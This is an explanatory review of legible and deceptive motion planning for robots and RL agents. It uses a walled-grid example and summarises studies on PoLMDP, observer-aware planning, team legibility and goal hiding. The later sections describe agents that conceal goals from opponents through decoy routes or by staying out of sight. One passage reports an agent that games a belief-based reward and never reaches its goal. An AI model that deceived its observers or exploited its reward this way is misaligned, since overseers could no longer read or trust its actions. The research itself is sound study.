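In the grid below, a robot starts at S and moves one cell at a time, horizontally or vertically. The # cells are walls. The robot's goal is A, but the observer thinks A and B are equally likely.

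```
.  A  .  .  .  B
.  #  #  .  #  #
.  #  #  .  #  #
.  #  #  .  #  #
.  .  .  S  .  .
```

The direct route goes up the middle lane and then left, which takes six steps. It shares its first four steps with the direct route to B. The robot can also go left along the bottom row, up the left lane and one cell right, which takes eight steps.

If each step costs 1 and β = 1, the legible reward depends only on how many steps from A and B the robot is after its move:

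$$r_{\text{leg}}=\frac{1}{1+\exp(d_A-d_B)}$$

| After step | Direct route: probability of A | Detour: probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 0.98 (arrives) | 0.98 |
| 8 | – | 0.98 (arrives) |

An observer can't infer the goal from the robot's first step to the left, because both goals are then seven steps away. After the second step, A is the likelier goal, which happens three steps earlier than on the direct route, but the whole route is two steps longer.

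Whether the detour is worthwhile depends on the partner. Suppose the partner has to meet the robot at its goal, needs k steps to get there, and sets off once it is 80 per cent sure of the goal. The pair finishes after the larger of 6 and 5 + k steps on the direct route, and the larger of 8 and 2 + k steps with the detour. The detour therefore saves time only if k is at least 4. With k = 10, it reduces the total from 15 steps to 12. Liu and colleagues give a similar example, in which a leader takes a longer route and the pair's total falls from 18 moves to 16.

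The legible reward alone doesn't ensure that the robot reaches A. In this grid, the robot earns 0.98 per step in the bottom left corner, as much as it would at A, so it could move back and forth there indefinitely. Liu and colleagues point out that it is hard to guarantee that a PoLMDP agent completes its task. Calculating the action values from a discounted reward at the goal helps, because the legible reward then rises as the robot gets closer to A.

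### Planning over the observer's belief

*Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) describes Miura and Zilberstein's 2021 observer-aware Markov decision process, in which the agent tracks what the observer should have concluded from the history so far. The agent's reward can depend on that belief. For legibility, the agent loses more reward the further the belief is from certainty about the true goal. For predictability, it loses reward in proportion to the chance that the observer's best guess about its next action or state is wrong.

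This flexibility makes planning much harder, because the agent has to consider every combination of a state and a belief. Even with a fixed number of steps, deciding whether any policy can reach a given total reward is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in general.

Lepers and colleagues extend the framework to observers who can see the agent only some of the time. In one maze with three possible goals, the observer could see the agent only while it was in a particular row or at its goal. An agent heading for the left goal went to the leftmost visible cell, then stepped out of it and back in several times before continuing. Each time, the observer believed more strongly that the agent was heading for the left goal.

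The agent's combined score for legibility and movement improved by about 13 per cent over the shortest route, for both the left and the middle goal. Judging by the reported movement figures, the trip to the left goal grew from roughly 14 steps to 16, but the trip to the middle goal grew from roughly 12 to 20.

Lepers and colleagues assumed how the observer reasons and didn't test that assumption with people. A softmax observer counts each reappearance as new evidence, but a person might well interpret the stepping back and forth as hesitation or a fault.

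Rewards based on an observer's beliefs can go wrong. In another experiment, an agent rewarded only for predictable actions never reached its goal. It found a place where the observer kept correctly predicting "down" while believing the agent was somewhere else. Adding a small penalty for each step fixed this.

### Adjusting a trained policy

Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, make an agent more legible without retraining it. The agent already has one trained policy for each possible purpose. When it follows policy π, it adjusts its action values to

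$$Q_{\text{leg}}(s,a)=Q(s,a)+\alpha\log P(\pi\mid s,a)$$

where P(π | s,a) is the probability that an observer would give to π after seeing this one action. The logarithm is zero if the action could come only from π, and strongly negative if the action points to another policy.

Suppose a robot in an open grid is heading for the top left corner, but the observer thinks the top right corner is also a possible goal. Going up and going left are equally efficient. Going up fits both goals, so P is 0.50 and the robot loses 0.69α. Going left raises P to 0.88, so the robot loses only 0.13α. Any positive α therefore makes the robot go left first, which adds no steps.

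This method wouldn't find the detour in the walled grid, however large α is. The first step left is as uninformative as the first step up, and the adjustment doesn't account for what later steps would reveal. A PoLMDP agent can find the detour because it adds up legible rewards along the whole route.

In Persiani and Hellström's larger experiment, an agent moved through tunnels with patches of four colours. It earned a point for each cell of its own colour and lost ten points for hitting an obstacle, which also ended the episode. They trained the agent with ε = 0.1 and tested it with a greedy policy.

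| α | Share of own colour's reward collected | Share of other colours' reward collected | Tunnels completed | Observer's average probability for the right policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 99% | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 95% | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 96% | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 95% | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 87% | 0.51 |

The agent became easier to identify mainly by keeping away from the other colours. Persiani and Hellström conclude that moderate values of α do little harm to the agent's performance. This holds for reward, but even at α = 0.1 the share of tunnels ending in a collision rose from 1 to 5 per cent.

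The observer in this test was the same model the method optimises against, which uses the agent's own action values. A real observer with different expectations would probably identify the policy less often.

### Experiments with teams

Liu and colleagues studied agents that learn to be legible while their teammates learn to read them. They add a bonus to the task reward whenever an action moves the teammates' estimated belief closer to the truth. If b_t is the probability that they give to the agent's true goal, the bonus can be written as

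$$\beta\big(\log b_t-\log b_{t-1}\big)$$

where β is now the weight on legibility. (Liu and colleagues define it with a divergence that is infinite whenever the teammates are unsure, so this is the version with the two distributions swapped.) The bonuses along a route add up to β times the total change in log b. Without discounting, two routes that leave the teammates equally sure at the end therefore earn the same bonus. Discounting favours the earlier signal, and so does the task reward if the team finishes sooner.

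Their main test was a maze of 10 by 16 cells with four exits. The leader knew which exit was the target, the follower had to infer it, and both had to reach it. The table shows average scores over five or six runs.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Q-learning with goal inference and legibility bonus | 0.89 ± 0.05 |
| Independent Q-learning | 0.54 ± 0.03 |
| VDN | 0.49 ± 0.46 |
| QMIX | −0.09 ± 0.30 |
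| Deep Q-learning with goal inference and legibility bonus | −0.11 ± 0.13 |
| SARSA with goal inference and legibility bonus | −0.19 ± 0.07 |
| MAVEN | −0.22 ± 0.02 |

Two of the three algorithms that used the bonus scored far below plain independent learners. The best version's follower also had an explicit method for inferring the goal, so that version's lead over the baselines isn't due to legibility alone.

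Comparisons with β = 0 are more informative because the follower still infers the goal but the leader gets no bonus. With Q-learning and no bonus, the follower identified the exit in fewer than 70 per cent of episodes and needed nearly half the journey. With a strong bonus, it identified the exit almost every time and needed about a quarter of the journey. But when Liu and colleagues raised β from 0.01 to 0.1, the team's score fell even though the follower's guesses kept improving. With SARSA, a small bonus raised the success rate only from 15 to 20 per cent.

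Faria and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by changing only the leader. The leader knew the order in which the pair had to collect six food items, and the follower had to infer each next item. Both had to be present to pick up an item. The leader followed either an ordinary optimal policy or a PoLMDP policy, and the follower used Bayesian inference in both cases. Faria and colleagues ran about 250 simulations with each leader on each of seven grid sizes.

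With the legible leader, the follower identified the next item half a step to a full step sooner on grids up to 8×8, and about 8 to 17 steps sooner on grids from 10×10 to 20×20. Faria and colleagues call the gain significant at every size, but their test gives p = 0.08 on the 5×5 grid, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Teams with a legible leader also finished in significantly fewer steps on five of the seven grids. The difference was about one step on the 5×5 and 8×8 grids.

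The pattern reversed when two hunters had to catch seven prey in a set order. On a 10×10 grid, the legible leader cut the average total from about 113 steps to 90. It made no difference to the total on 15×15 and 20×20 grids, and on the largest grid the follower didn't identify the next prey any sooner. Faria and colleagues suggest that in a large space, the prey had time to cluster while the leader was signalling. The prey kept as far as possible from all the hunters without trying to infer anything, so the lost advantage would come from the leader's detours.

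None of these experiments used people as observers. The followers in Liu's study were learning agents, and the one in Faria's was a program with a fixed inference rule. Some evidence from people comes from a 2015 robot-arm study by Dragan and others, described in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026), in which people had to act on a robot's predicted goal. Legible movements made the collaboration more fluent, and people preferred them to efficient ones.

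### Legibility while the agent is still exploring

With an off-policy method such as Q-learning, an agent can learn a legible policy from exploratory data and then follow it without random actions. Persiani and Hellström's tunnel agent explored only during training. Faria and colleagues first trained a joint optimal policy, then trained the legible leader alongside teammates that followed that policy. In both cases, the agent had finished exploring before any observer relied on its actions to infer its goal.

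Staying legible is harder during learning, because a single exploratory step can point to the wrong goal. Suppose the robot in the walled grid has taken the direct route to the top of the middle lane, where it can go left, right or back down. At ε = 0.1 it goes right 3.3 per cent of the time, and when it does, the observer gives B a probability of 0.88. A partner that acts once it is 80 per cent sure will then set off for the wrong goal.

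A designer could prevent this by limiting exploration to actions that don't mislead. If g\* is the true goal, the robot would explore only among actions that satisfy

$$P(g^*\mid \text{past},a)\;\ge\;P(g^*\mid \text{past})$$

At the start, all three available moves leave the probability of A at 0.50, so the robot can try any of them. At the top of the lane, it can still try going down but not right.

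If the walls hid a shortcut to A that began on the right, this rule would keep the robot from ever discovering it. The robot also needs the best action values for every goal to work out what an action reveals, but it is still learning those values. Liu and colleagues similarly criticize the PoLMDP for requiring optimal policies, which are hard to obtain while every agent's policy keeps changing.

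None of the studies in this section tests limiting exploration to actions that don't mislead observers, or measures how exploration affects legibility. Liu's agents explored with epsilon-greedy while their followers learned to infer goals, so the noise affected those results, but the study didn't vary ε separately. A direct test would hold the legibility bonus fixed, vary ε, and record how soon the follower identifies the goal. It could then repeat the runs with exploration limited to actions that don't mislead.

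A follower that learns from a noisy leader may also expect the noise to continue. It would then draw weaker conclusions than it should once the leader stops exploring.

### When the agent misjudges the observer

All these methods depend on the agent's assumptions about how the observer reasons. Persiani and Hellström (2026) argue that the agent should compute legibility using the observer's model of the agent, which may differ from the agent's own model of the task.

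Suppose the observer of the walled grid believes that the left lane is blocked and that the only way to either goal is up the middle. As the robot moves left along the bottom row, it gets further from both goals by the same amount, so the observer's probability for A stays at 0.50. After three steps, the robot wrongly assumes that the observer is 98 per cent sure of the goal. The robot then enters the left lane, which the observer thought was impossible.

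The observer may also consider goals that the robot doesn't know about. If it thinks the robot might be heading for a third goal, C, in the top left corner, then it gives C a probability of 0.73 and A only 0.27 by the time the robot reaches the bottom left corner. The detour has made the observer less sure of A than it would have been of either goal on the direct route.

A robot can't correct such errors by exaggerating its movements. It may have to explain its behaviour in words, or learn what the observer expects. Persiani and Hellström's 2022 method lets designers use a separate set of action values for the observer, but someone still has to find out what those values should be.

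### Sharing or hiding a goal

An agent that competes with the observer may want to conceal its goal. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, train an agent, Alice, to do either. She maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r]+\beta\, I(A;G\mid S),\qquad I(A;G\mid S)=\mathbb{E}\big[D\big(\pi_g(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big]$$

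The information term I measures how much an agent's actions reveal about its goal by comparing π_g, its policy for the current goal, with π₀, its average policy over all goals. A positive β rewards the agent for revealing the goal and a negative β for hiding it. In the walled grid, a robot at the top of the middle lane reveals one bit if it goes left for A and right for B. Inside the lane it reveals nothing, because it goes up for either goal.

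Strouse and colleagues first trained Alice alone, lowering her entropy bonus from 0.5 to 0.005. They then froze her policy and trained a second agent, Bob, who could see her actions but didn't know the goal. In a 5×5 grid with a possible goal in each top corner, the Alice who shared information about the goal moved sideways at once, while the one who hid it moved up for as long as she could without lengthening her route. Bob took about 30 per cent longer to reach the goal when Alice was hiding it. These results use the best of ten Bobs for each Alice, so they describe a capable observer rather than a typical one.

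In a second game, each agent needed a key to open one of two doors. Bob had a shorter route, so Alice would lose the race if she revealed her door early. She could pick up a key that fitted only her door, or go further for a master key that fitted both. With no information term or a positive one, she always took the shortest route, and Bob beat or tied her in nearly every episode. With a negative β, she learned to fetch the master key in about half of cases, and Bob beat or tied her much less than half the time.

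Alice needs no model of Bob, so the method is easy to use with unknown partners. However, the information term has the same value whichever action goes with which goal. If she moved right to signal the left door and left to signal the right one, she would reveal just as much. Bob could learn this code because he trained by watching her, but a stranger would misread it. Methods that assume an observer who expects efficient movement are less likely to produce such private conventions.

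### Several observers with different motives

Alice's β applies to everyone who can see her, so it can't help a friend and mislead an opponent at the same time. Liu and colleagues' method lets an agent give more weight to some teammates' beliefs than to others. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) also allows for opponents. Each observer has a motive between −1 and 1 and a region it can see. The robot looks for a path that is legible to observers with positive motives and illegible to those with negative ones.

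They score the legibility of a path of length T by averaging the probability of the true goal G, with more weight on early moments:

$$\text{legibility}=\frac{\int_0^T P(G\mid\text{path up to }t)\,(T-t)\,dt}{\int_0^T (T-t)\,dt}$$

Illegibility is 1 minus this score. If an observer can see the whole walled grid, the direct route scores about 0.52 and the detour about 0.76, with the starting position as time zero.

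The robot can deceive an opponent by keeping several goals equally plausible or by heading for a decoy. In the walled grid, the direct route already keeps the goal ambiguous to the opponent for four steps, without adding any steps. To use B as a decoy, the robot would go up the lane, take one step right and then turn back. The opponent would give B a probability of 0.88 after the fifth step, but the robot would need eight steps in total.

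The robot can also reveal its goal to one observer and not another if they see different places. Suppose a friend sees only the bottom row and an opponent sees only the middle lane. If the robot takes the detour, the friend is 98 per cent sure that the goal is A after three steps, and the opponent never sees the robot.

Yammanuru and colleagues assume that an observer who sees nothing gives the true goal a probability of zero, so they treat staying out of sight as perfect concealment. But an opponent who knew the grid could treat an empty middle lane as evidence for A, because a robot taking the shortest route to B would have entered that lane on its first step.
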